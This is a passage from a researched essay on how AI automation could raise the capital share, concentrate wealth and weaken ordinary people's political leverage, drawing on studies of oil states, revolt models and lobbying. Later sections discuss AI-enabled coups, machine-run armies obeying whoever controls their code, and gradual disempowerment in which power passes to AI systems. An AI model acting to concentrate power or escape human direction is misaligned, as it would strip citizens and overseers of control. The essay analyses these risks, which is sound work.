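| Top 0.1% | 15% | 25% |
| Next 0.9% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Next 9% | 36% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 29% | 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The dollar amounts in Duprey (2026), *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, work out to an average of about 24 million dollars of stock per household in the top 1 per cent and 5,500 dollars in the bottom half. If AI raised all share prices by 20 per cent, the average gain would be 4.8 million dollars in the top 1 per cent and 1,100 dollars in the bottom half.

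The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for stocks. If capital received all income and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American coefficient to rise above 0.75, because automation would raise income from companies more than income from houses.

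The Fed's figures are less precise than they look. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed surveys families only every three years, fills in the quarters between surveys and projects forward from the latest one. The figures for mid-2026 came out in September, before the Fed published its 2025 survey, so they probably rest on the pattern of ownership in 2022. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Fed also assumes every group owns the same mix of stocks. The stock category includes private corporations as well as listed ones. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page made this clearer in June 2026 by renaming its separate "private businesses" category "unincorporated businesses". Private AI companies belong mostly to founders, employees and large investors, so their ownership is probably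 more concentrated than the table shows. Barr said in July that the top tenth held 59 per cent of wealth, but the Fed's figures add up to 69 per cent.

Pension savings are much more widely spread. The top 0.1 per cent hold only 1.2 per cent of the money in retirement accounts whose payout depends on investment returns, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the next 0.9 per cent hold 10.6 per cent, according to a companion FRED series. The top 1 per cent hold a smaller share, 6.6 per cent, of traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income. A nurse with a retirement account therefore receives a little of the capital share. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

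Housing is the main asset of families in the lower half of the wealth distribution and makes up about half of their wealth. When house prices crashed after 2007, these families' share of national wealth fell from several per cent to less than 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is worse placed than almost any other asset to gain from automation, because nobody needs it to build or run computers and robots. The land under it is also worth little, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

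Rosenthal and Burke (2020), in *Who's Left to Tax?*, estimated that foreigners owned about 40 per cent of American corporate stock in 2019, counting the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A dividend paid to a Canadian pension fund is part of the American capital share, but no American household receives it, so a rise in that share widens the gap between Americans by less than the household figures suggest. In poorer countries, foreign ownership can do more harm. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's estimate that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Poor countries have caught up in recent decades by combining their plentiful labour with imported machines, but under full automation plentiful labour would no longer be an advantage. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

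A rise in the capital share adds less to the top tenth's share of income where wealth is less concentrated, as in Britain. The Office for National Statistics estimated, from a survey covering 2018 to 2020, that the wealthiest tenth of British households held 43 per cent of wealth and the poorer half held 9 per cent. Part of the difference from the United States arises because household surveys miss some of the very rich. But if capital income followed those shares, and the top tenth earned 30 per cent of pay, a 20-point rise in the capital share would add less than 3 points to the top tenth's share of income, compared with 8 in the American example.

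### How automation raises the return on wealth

Those examples keep ownership fixed while the capital share rises. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) consider the effect of this on inequality small compared with the actual rise. In their theory, automation also concentrates ownership by raising the return on wealth.

In the simplest version of their model, each household's wealth grows at a rate g until a "dissipation shock" leaves it with nothing but its wages. The shock stands for the ways in which families lose fortunes, such as a generation that spends everything and leaves nothing to its children. Wealth here includes the value of future wages, which the shock does not touch. If a fraction p of households suffers a shock each year, total wealth is stable only when the growth of all wealth equals the loss of financial assets:

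g × (assets + value of future wages) = p × assets

Dividing both sides by p and by total wealth shows that g/p equals assets' share of total wealth. This share is also the capital share of income after depreciation, because assets and future wages earn the same rate of return. A higher capital share therefore raises g/p, the growth rate of fortunes relative to the rate at which families lose them.

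Suppose 4 per cent of households suffer a shock each year. With a net capital share of 25 per cent, g is 1 per cent, so a fortune takes 69 years to double and one household in 16 avoids a shock for that long. With a net capital share of 35 per cent, g is 1.4 per cent, so doubling takes 50 years and one household in seven avoids a shock. The same odds apply to each further doubling, so the difference is greatest among the largest fortunes.

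Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the interest on safe government bonds has fallen. Their simple model produces much less inequality than there is in the data, so they add risky investments and then simulate the automation of routine jobs. In the simulation, real wages fall for low- and middle-wage workers, and inequality among top incomes rises by about three quarters of the measured increase. The share of the top 1 per cent's income that goes to its highest-income tenth rises from 35 to 45 per cent.

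The three-quarters figure is probably too high. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation so that it accounts for the entire fall in the labour share since 1980, but imports, market power and accounting rules explain some of that fall. The mechanism also depends on a limited supply of savings. In the textbook model, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return, so automation cannot raise the return for long.

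*AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), applies this model to AI in Britain. About 60 per cent of British workers around the 90th percentile of income have jobs that AI could largely do, compared with 15 per cent around the 10th. In the model, AI therefore cuts high wages and raises low ones, and the Gini coefficient for wages falls by 1.7 points. But high earners also own most of the shares, and returns on shares rise, so the Gini coefficient for wealth rises by 7.2 points. Routine automation, by comparison, raises the wage coefficient by 2.1 points and the wealth coefficient by 6.9.

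Rockall and colleagues find similar wealth effects for AI and older automation because they assume that both affect 30 per cent of hours worked. The study is thus informative about which workers lose, but the size of the wealth effect follows largely from that assumption. The narrowing of wages is also fragile, because when they allow AI to make high earners more productive as well as replace them, wage inequality falls by less and might not fall at all. They also leave out the self-employed and entrepreneurs, who include many of the largest owners.

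### Saving, private firms and inheritance

The higher saving rates and returns that Piketty attributes to the rich can widen the wealth gap quickly. A family with 10 million dollars that earns 7 per cent a year and saves four fifths of that income starts out 100 times as wealthy as a family with 100,000 dollars that earns 4 per cent and saves half. After 50 years it would be about 570 times as wealthy. In the past, wages limited the gap because poorer families could also save from their pay. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this limit.

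Fixed costs may explain why large investors earn higher returns. A large fund can pay for better managers and for research into investments that small savers are never offered. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. The most valuable of these investments are young companies, which grow very fast while they are still private. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent now. The usual explanation is that companies' value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and that companies don't want to reveal, so large investors who can inspect it will pay more than the public would.

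Trammell and Patel's example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in which the sultan of Oman could invest but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. That changed within months. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI and began trading on the stock market in June 2026, which made Musk the first trillionaire, as The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports. AI companies do go public, but by then the early investors have already gained from years of growth. Ordinary shareholders also own small pieces of private AI firms through listed ones, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI.

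Inheritance would matter more if wages became a less important source of wealth. Most people now build wealth by saving from their pay, and older families have had longer to do it. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest in America, while the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). In a fully automated economy, a child's eventual wealth would depend only on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back through work. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. They also expect charitable foundations to grow, because American law requires them to pay out only 5 per cent of their assets a year, and returns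 in such an economy would probably be many times higher.

### What breaks up fortunes

Those forecasts depend on full automation. So far, people who started companies have regularly overtaken people who inherited shares in old ones. Zwick points out that some of the biggest companies rose from obscurity within the past ten years, while others that did well a decade ago are now struggling. The Fed's data do not follow the same households over time, so they cannot show how many families drop out of the top 0.1 per cent. Trammell and Patel accept that this turnover has limited inherited wealth, but think it would end once AI did the work of entrepreneurs, because the owners of the AI would also own the new companies.

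Market crashes also shrink the largest fortunes. In early 1998 the average household in the top 0.1 per cent was 6.5 times as wealthy as one in the rest of the top 1 per cent. By early 2003, after the dot-com crash, the ratio had fallen to about 5. It rose again before the financial crisis and reached a record 7.7 in mid-2026.

AI shares then fell sharply. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 per cent below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Starting from the mid-2026 figures, a 12 per cent fall in all share prices would reduce the top 1 per cent's share of wealth from 32.5 to about 31.7 per cent. That would undo less than a year's rise, returning the share to its level in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg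 Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

Share prices are also an imperfect guide to capital income. Trammell and Patel note that automation could raise companies' dividends while lowering their share prices, because fast growth would push up interest rates and make a dollar of future profit worth less today.

### What political money buys

The best evidence is that money buys access to politicians. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. All the prospective attendees had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors.

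Evidence that money changes votes in Congress is much weaker. In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In three out of four cases, the effect of contributions was statistically insignificant or the opposite of what was expected. The review also pointed out that companies give little compared with what government decisions are worth to them, and should give far more if such sums could buy votes. Most of that research predates 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies and unions may spend without limit on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Wealthy people now give very large sums to super PACs, which collect money for such spending. Musk spent more than 250 million dollars on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald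 Trump, and then led a White House effort to shrink the federal government.

Lobbying can pay very well. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) studied a temporary tax cut on foreign profits that Congress passed in 2004 and found that companies saved more than 220 dollars in tax for every dollar they had spent lobbying for it. But that campaign succeeded. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues, most of them chosen because lobbyists happened to be working on them, and found little connection between a side's money and its success. Wealthy groups were often on both sides, and usually nothing changed. Money may still have influence when nothing changes, because existing law already reflects earlier lobbying and the groups that benefit from it only need to prevent change.

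Owners of news companies can influence what voters learn. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Martin and McCrain examined local television stations before and after the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large station owner, bought them in 2017. The stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right compared with other stations in the same cities. They also lost some viewers, so audience demand does not explain the change. The study covers only one owner and does not measure any effect on votes.

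### Whether the rich get their way

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied whose wishes American policy follows. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each change among people with middle and high incomes, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. The government adopted about 18 per cent of changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, they found that support among people with middle incomes made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a change.

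Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 questions where the two majorities disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, showed with simulated data that when the two groups' opinions are so alike, Gilens and Page's method can miss influence that the middle has. He also pointed out that their statistical model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

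Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. They used the phrase "democracy by coincidence" for a pattern in which ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. Branham and colleagues count wins, which treats a 51 per cent majority like a 90 per cent one and so can miss the influence of strongly held views. Still, a 53 to 47 split in wins is hard to reconcile with the claim that the middle has no influence. The critics' evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that affluent Americans have somewhat more influence than their numbers would give them.

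Neither side's data are about the owners of capital. Gilens and Page's affluent citizens are at the 90th percentile of income, about 146,000 dollars per household in 2012. Many were professionals living on their salaries, and the very rich may want different things. Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 people in the Chicago area with an average wealth of about 14 million dollars. Only 19 per cent thought the government should make sure that everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68 per cent of the public. The sample is very small and local, but the gap is large, and the question would matter a great deal if AI replaced many workers.

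### AI companies' political spending

AI companies began spending heavily on politics in 2025. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules to replace state AI laws, launched that August with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. Meta set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

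Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying. Anthropic's rose from about 0.7 million dollars in 2024 to about 3 million in 2025, and OpenAI's from under 2 million to about 3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about 26 million in 2025.

These amounts are small for the industry. Nvidia made about $125 million in profit every 15 hours in the year to January 2025. The companies could spend many times more, and a higher capital share would hardly change what they can afford. The public figures are a minimum, because nonprofit groups such as Public First Action do not have to name their donors.

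AI companies are funding both sides of the argument over regulation, which limits how much the industry's money can influence policy. On questions where their interests agree, such as taxes on computing or capital income, no company would have the same reason to fund the opposing side.

### Owning a company and controlling it

Whoever controls a company decides its political spending, and control can be far more concentrated than ownership. Many technology companies have one class of share with a single vote and another, held mostly by the founders, with ten. If a founder holds only ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder needs just over 9 per cent of the company for a majority of the votes. With 13.5 per cent, the founder casts 61 per cent of the votes, which is close to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. He can decide how much Meta spends on elections, while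 the other shareholders bear about 87 cents of every dollar.

A group can also control a company while owning little or none of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of its board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, though the foundation owned only about a quarter of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025. The people who receive these companies' profits are therefore not always the people who decide what the AI systems may do or which politicians the companies support.

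Pension savers own a great deal of stock through funds, but the fund managers usually vote on their behalf. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at the 500 largest listed American companies. Spreading stocks more widely through such funds would make incomes more equal, but most of the new owners would have no say in what the companies do. Even the fund managers cannot outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

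## Whether people lose political leverage when their labour is not needed

Most people own little capital and control no company, but many still have some say in how their countries are run. One explanation is that rulers and owners need their work, taxes and military service, which people can refuse to give. Over two centuries, people have used the threat of refusal to win the vote, schools and pensions. If machines did the work, produced the income that governments tax and did the fighting, rulers and owners would lose little by rejecting such demands, and they might also take back what earlier generations won.

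Governments' dependence on workers is easy to see in tax revenue. In 2024 about 84 per cent of American federal revenue came from payroll taxes and the individual income tax. Part of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but most of the 84 per cent is a tax on work. It is harder to establish the historical claim that people won their rights because others needed their work.

### Revolt, usefulness and money

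The best-known theory of why the vote spread is that elites extended it to prevent revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a rich elite that governs a poor majority, which can occasionally threaten to revolt. In a crisis the elite can promise to spend more on the poor, but everyone knows that it could break the promise once the threat passes. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority then sets taxes itself. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, similarly defended the Reform Act of 1832 as a way to prevent revolution.

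The events behind that Act are an early test of how automation affects leverage. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that had taken much of their winter work, in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The labourers had influence even though machines were replacing them, because they could still do damage. But they gained little from it, since the Act gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and the courts hanged 19 rioters and sentenced about 500 to transportation to Australia.

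In 2021 Ben Garfinkel applied Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. In his account, industrialisation made democracy less threatening to the rich, because breaking up a car factory destroys more of its value than dividing up an estate does, and because industrialists benefit from the schools that voters demand. It also made resisting democracy more dangerous, since workers lived close together in cities, filled mass armies and could halt long supply chains. Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. Owners would gain nothing from an educated public, a large class living on welfare would want more redistribution, and machines could put down protests. He adds that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries that states have existed. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracies arose from unusual conditions that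 may not last.

Automation could instead make owners more willing to tolerate democracy. Trammell and Patel expect it to make capital more mobile, because robot factories would not have to be near skilled workers. Owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from voters, because voters can take less from them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) attribute people's leverage more to their economic usefulness than to the threat of revolt. They argue that states and companies invest in people because capable people bring in taxes and profits. Technology companies give engineers free meals for the same reason. Once machines bring in the money, schools would no longer pay for themselves. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have less reason to employ them.

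*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit influence over a state, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state cannot run without them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks losing their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent. In their account, the public can lose influence without anyone planning to seize power, because governments automate offices and armies to keep up with rival states. Power might even pass to AI systems that no owner really directs.

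Kulveit and colleagues point to public schooling, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, as evidence that states cater to people they depend on. But Paglayan (2022) found in *Education or Indoctrination?* that European and Latin American governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience. Her findings are better evidence that states respond to rebellion. A government that fears disorder may keep paying for schools whether or not it needs workers.

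A third version of the argument concerns money. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which AI makes incomes more unequal, inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. Their 2024 summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, adds that a sudden loss of jobs could speed up the loop and permanently weaken ordinary citizens' political voice. This version depends on who owns the machines and how far money can buy policy, rather than on whether anyone needs workers. The American evidence on whether money buys policy is mixed.

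### Buying peace or enforcing it

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, add the threat of revolt to a task model. Each worker decides whether to join an uprising by weighing the wage she would give up against what she would gain if enough others joined. If the uprising succeeds, the workers take the income from capital. In the simplest version, the chance that the existing order survives is

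labour share / (β × capital share)

where β measures how attractive a successful revolt is compared with capital income per worker.

Suppose β is 2. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 75 per cent. If automation cuts the labour share to 40 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Owners' share of output rises from 40 to 60 per cent, but they are much more likely to lose it, so their expected income falls from 30 to 20 per cent of output. The capital share multiplied by the chance of survival always equals the labour share divided by β, so owners as a group do best when total wages are as high as possible. They would want less automation than competing firms choose, because each firm ignores its own small effect on the risk of revolt.

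That common interest disappears if the state can suppress revolts. A state that represents owners can keep order by taxing income to fund public services, which give workers something to lose, or by paying for repression. Spending on services has to grow as automation advances, while repression costs a fixed fraction of output however many tasks machines do. As capital accumulates, repression becomes cheaper, unless the threat of revolt is so weak that a little spending on services removes it. The repressive state then pushes automation beyond the level that maximises output, because this lowers workers' share of income. Allowing firms to create new tasks for people does not change the result.

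Owners in the model make a similar calculation about democracy. Suppose repression costs 20 per cent of output and fails 5 per cent of the time. When capital earns nearly all income, a coup would leave owners with 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent, of output on average, so they prefer one if voters would tax them at more than 24 per cent. The threshold would fall to about 10 per cent if AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 5 per cent of output, and rise to 67 per cent if repression cost 65 per cent, as in one of the paper's illustrations. Nobody has measured the true cost, so the model can show that automation makes repression more attractive but not how likely a coup is.

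Some of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the danger. Its workers always vote for the highest possible tax, but real voters often don't. The top rate of US federal income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 37 per cent while inequality rose. Governments have also responded to displaced workers in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that the Mexican state used repression when miners feared losing their jobs, while the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners in response to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

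### What oil states show

Countries that depend on oil and minerals are the closest existing parallel to an economy that does not need most people's work. Autor and Kausik note that such countries typically have low labour shares and poor records on democracy. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their governments are funded by rents from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens.

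*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. Ross suggested that governments with oil money tax people lightly, so people demand less of a say, and that the money also pays for large security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than other countries to have authoritarian rulers.

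Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found large amounts of oil there in 1938, so oil cannot be the only reason it is not a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it came to depend more on resources. They found no such effect. In the 2011 published version, they argue that earlier studies had probably mistaken lasting differences between countries for the effects of oil.

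In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data, which begin in 1800. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They explain the change by the fact that governments in developing countries captured the oil income in the 1970s that foreign companies had previously taken. If so, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the ruler gets the money.

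Income from AI could go to governments or to private owners. A government that collected most of it directly would resemble an oil state after 1980. If private companies kept the profits, the government would have to tax those companies, which would gain the leverage that workers had lost. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

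Oil money can also protect democracy. *Crude Democracy* (Dunning, 2008) gives the example of Venezuela, which kept electing its governments through the 1970s while generals ruled much of South America. Venezuelan governments could spend on the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich had little reason to support a coup.

Some rulers provide for their people even when they do not need their work. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to a serious insurgency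 early in the sultan's rule, which led him to expand public services to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that rebellion would win such concessions under advanced AI, because a state that could detect and defeat every uprising would have no reason to make them.

The Gulf states also show that workers can be needed and still have little political leverage. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have no political rights and usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. Citizens, whose work these economies need much less, get generous public benefits but little say in government. People's leverage seems to depend on how easily a ruler can replace them and on what they could do if he treated them badly.

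Norway is the usual counterexample. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. These findings are encouraging for rich democracies that might soon receive large incomes from AI. But Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so its experience is good evidence that a democracy can cope with a large resource income but weak evidence about what happens when a democracy no longer needs people's labour.

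### The capital share and the fall of democracies

Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, tested the link between the capital share and democracy more directly, measuring inequality by the share of industrial value added that went to capital in countries around the world from 1960 to 2000. A higher capital share had no overall effect on whether dictatorships became democracies, but it made democracies more likely to fall. Houle argues that inequality makes poor people want democracy more and makes elites resist it more, so the two effects cancel out in a dictatorship. In a democracy, he argues, the poor already have the vote, so inequality mainly strengthens the elite's motive to overthrow it.

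The result fits Acemoglu and colleagues' prediction about coups, but it may not apply to countries like the United States. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Some richer democracies have fallen since, such as Thailand's in 2014, but nearly all the democracies that fell in Houle's period were poor or middle-income.

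The reasons for those collapses also varied. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined transitions between 1980 and 2000 case by case and found that conflict between elites and the masses drove less than a third of the falls from democracy to dictatorship. Democracies with a high capital share may therefore have had other weaknesses, such as a politically ambitious army. These data cannot show whether wealth alone protects democracy, because every rich democracy so far has also depended on its workers.

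### Votes without work

Rulers already depend less on military service than they once did. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. But people may have lost some leverage over how heavily the rich are taxed. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Those rates have since fallen a long way, though the end of mass armies is only one possible reason.

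The treatment of retired people suggests that votes can protect people who are no longer useful to the economy. Most retired people do no paid work and are too old for the army, but Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, take more than a third of federal spending. Politicians rarely dare to cut either, partly because older people vote in large numbers. However, younger people, most of whom still work, also support these programmes, because they want their parents to be looked after and expect to be old themselves one day.

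Trammell and Patel think that a country could keep democratic control of the state after labour lost its importance, as long as it did not assume this would happen by default. The main difficulty is that an election result has no effect unless officials, police and soldiers act on it. A president who loses an election and tries to stay in office needs thousands of people to cooperate. If machines guarded the buildings and ran the ministries, the outcome would depend on whose instructions the machines followed.

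Drago and Laine point out that AI armies could make coups easier, because fewer people would have to agree, or harder, because code can restrict who may give which orders more tightly than custom can. Machines that act only with the approval of several independent bodies, such as a court and a legislature, could provide some of the protection that now comes from soldiers' willingness to refuse orders, but they would provide none if one office could change the code.

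### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel also question the assumption that people have real power only if production needs them. Power can also come from the ability to destroy, and they think AI may spread that ability, for example by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They do not want people to be able to cause destruction on a global scale, but they hope that, with some imagination, societies could arrange for everyone to keep enough power to demand a say in laws and in how resources are distributed.

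The ability to cause mass harm would be an uncomfortable basis for democracy. If many people could each cause a catastrophe, the government would have a strong reason to watch everyone, and most voters would probably support the surveillance. Threatening mass harm is also a poor way to pursue ordinary political demands, such as a better pension.

Past movements have gained more by refusing to cooperate than by using violence. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. One reason is that soldiers and police are reluctant to attack peaceful crowds and sometimes change sides, an advantage that movements would lose against automated forces.

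Workers who can stop a vital service have leverage far out of proportion to their pay. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers, roughly 0.03 per cent of the country's workforce, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. In an economy where machines did nearly everything, the few technicians who kept them running could have just as much leverage, even with a tiny labour share.

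Doing vital work does not give workers leverage if their employer can replace them quickly. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept planes flying. If AI could take over a job within days, the people doing it could no longer gain leverage by striking, even if their employers kept them on at the same pay. Workers could therefore lose their leverage well before the labour share falls.

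### Rivalry among the powerful

Owners must act together to stage a coup, as they do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Real owners compete with one another and have good reasons to fear a ruler nobody can restrain. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and the state later broke up his oil company. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant Group within two weeks of a speech in which he criticised them. Courts and elections protect rich people from the government and from each other, so the backers of a coup could lose far more than they spend on repression.

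Rivalry among elites can also benefit the public directly. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then spend money on things like sanitation instead of buying small groups of voters with favours. This motive does not depend on a threat of revolt or a need for workers, so it could outlast automation. But rivals can also settle matters among themselves, as medieval English kings and barons did when they bargained over their rights for centuries without giving most peasants a say.

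### Seizing power while wages are high

A small group could gain control of a country while the labour share stayed high. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that seizing power has required many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. AI would have to do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, or give one group capabilities that nobody else had, but it would not have to replace nurses, builders or cooks.

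The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and somewhat under a million police officers, together a little over 1 per cent of all workers. If machines replaced them all and nobody else, the labour share of the whole economy would fall by less than one percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share series would not change, because it excludes government.

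Power can be concentrated even when private owners receive little income. In the Soviet Union, the state owned almost all factories and most farmland, private capital income was tiny, and a few party leaders ran the country.

Capital's share of income can also be high when ownership is broad, for example if every citizen owned an equal part of the machines. Citizens' political power would then depend partly on whether they could vote their shares and whether the government could take the shares away. Someone living on a payment that an official can stop is in a weaker position than someone with the same income from property that a court will protect.

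### Power between countries

Countries also have leverage over one another because of what they can withhold. Many poor countries sell goods that depend on cheap labour. Clothing makes up more than four fifths of Bangladesh's exports. If robots made clothes as cheaply in richer countries, those countries would have less reason to trade with Bangladesh or to care about its stability. Drago and Laine expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need workers, and doubt that even the United States would extend a basic income to foreigners. People's prospects could then depend even more on where they were born.

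Trammell and Patel add that the country that attracts the most capital could outgrow all the others combined, after which no group of countries could put much pressure on it. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 20 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. Its output overtakes the rest of the world's after about seven years and is ten times as large after 22. If it grows by 5 per cent instead, overtaking takes 57 years. No large country has ever grown by 20 per cent a year for long, so the faster scenario depends on the explosive growth that some models of full automation predict.

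Some small countries would keep leverage because they control something scarce. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than two thirds of the world's cobalt. Natural resources account for only a small part of world income, but a supplier's leverage depends on how long its customers can do without its product, which income shares do not measure. Such leverage may not help ordinary people. According to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote, 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024.

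Competition between states has sometimes benefited ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed for war, and that this bargaining helped make states more responsive. Once armies and industries no longer depend on people, the same competition would give governments a reason to spend on chips and power stations instead of schools and clinics.

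## Whether taxes or shared ownership would spread the gains

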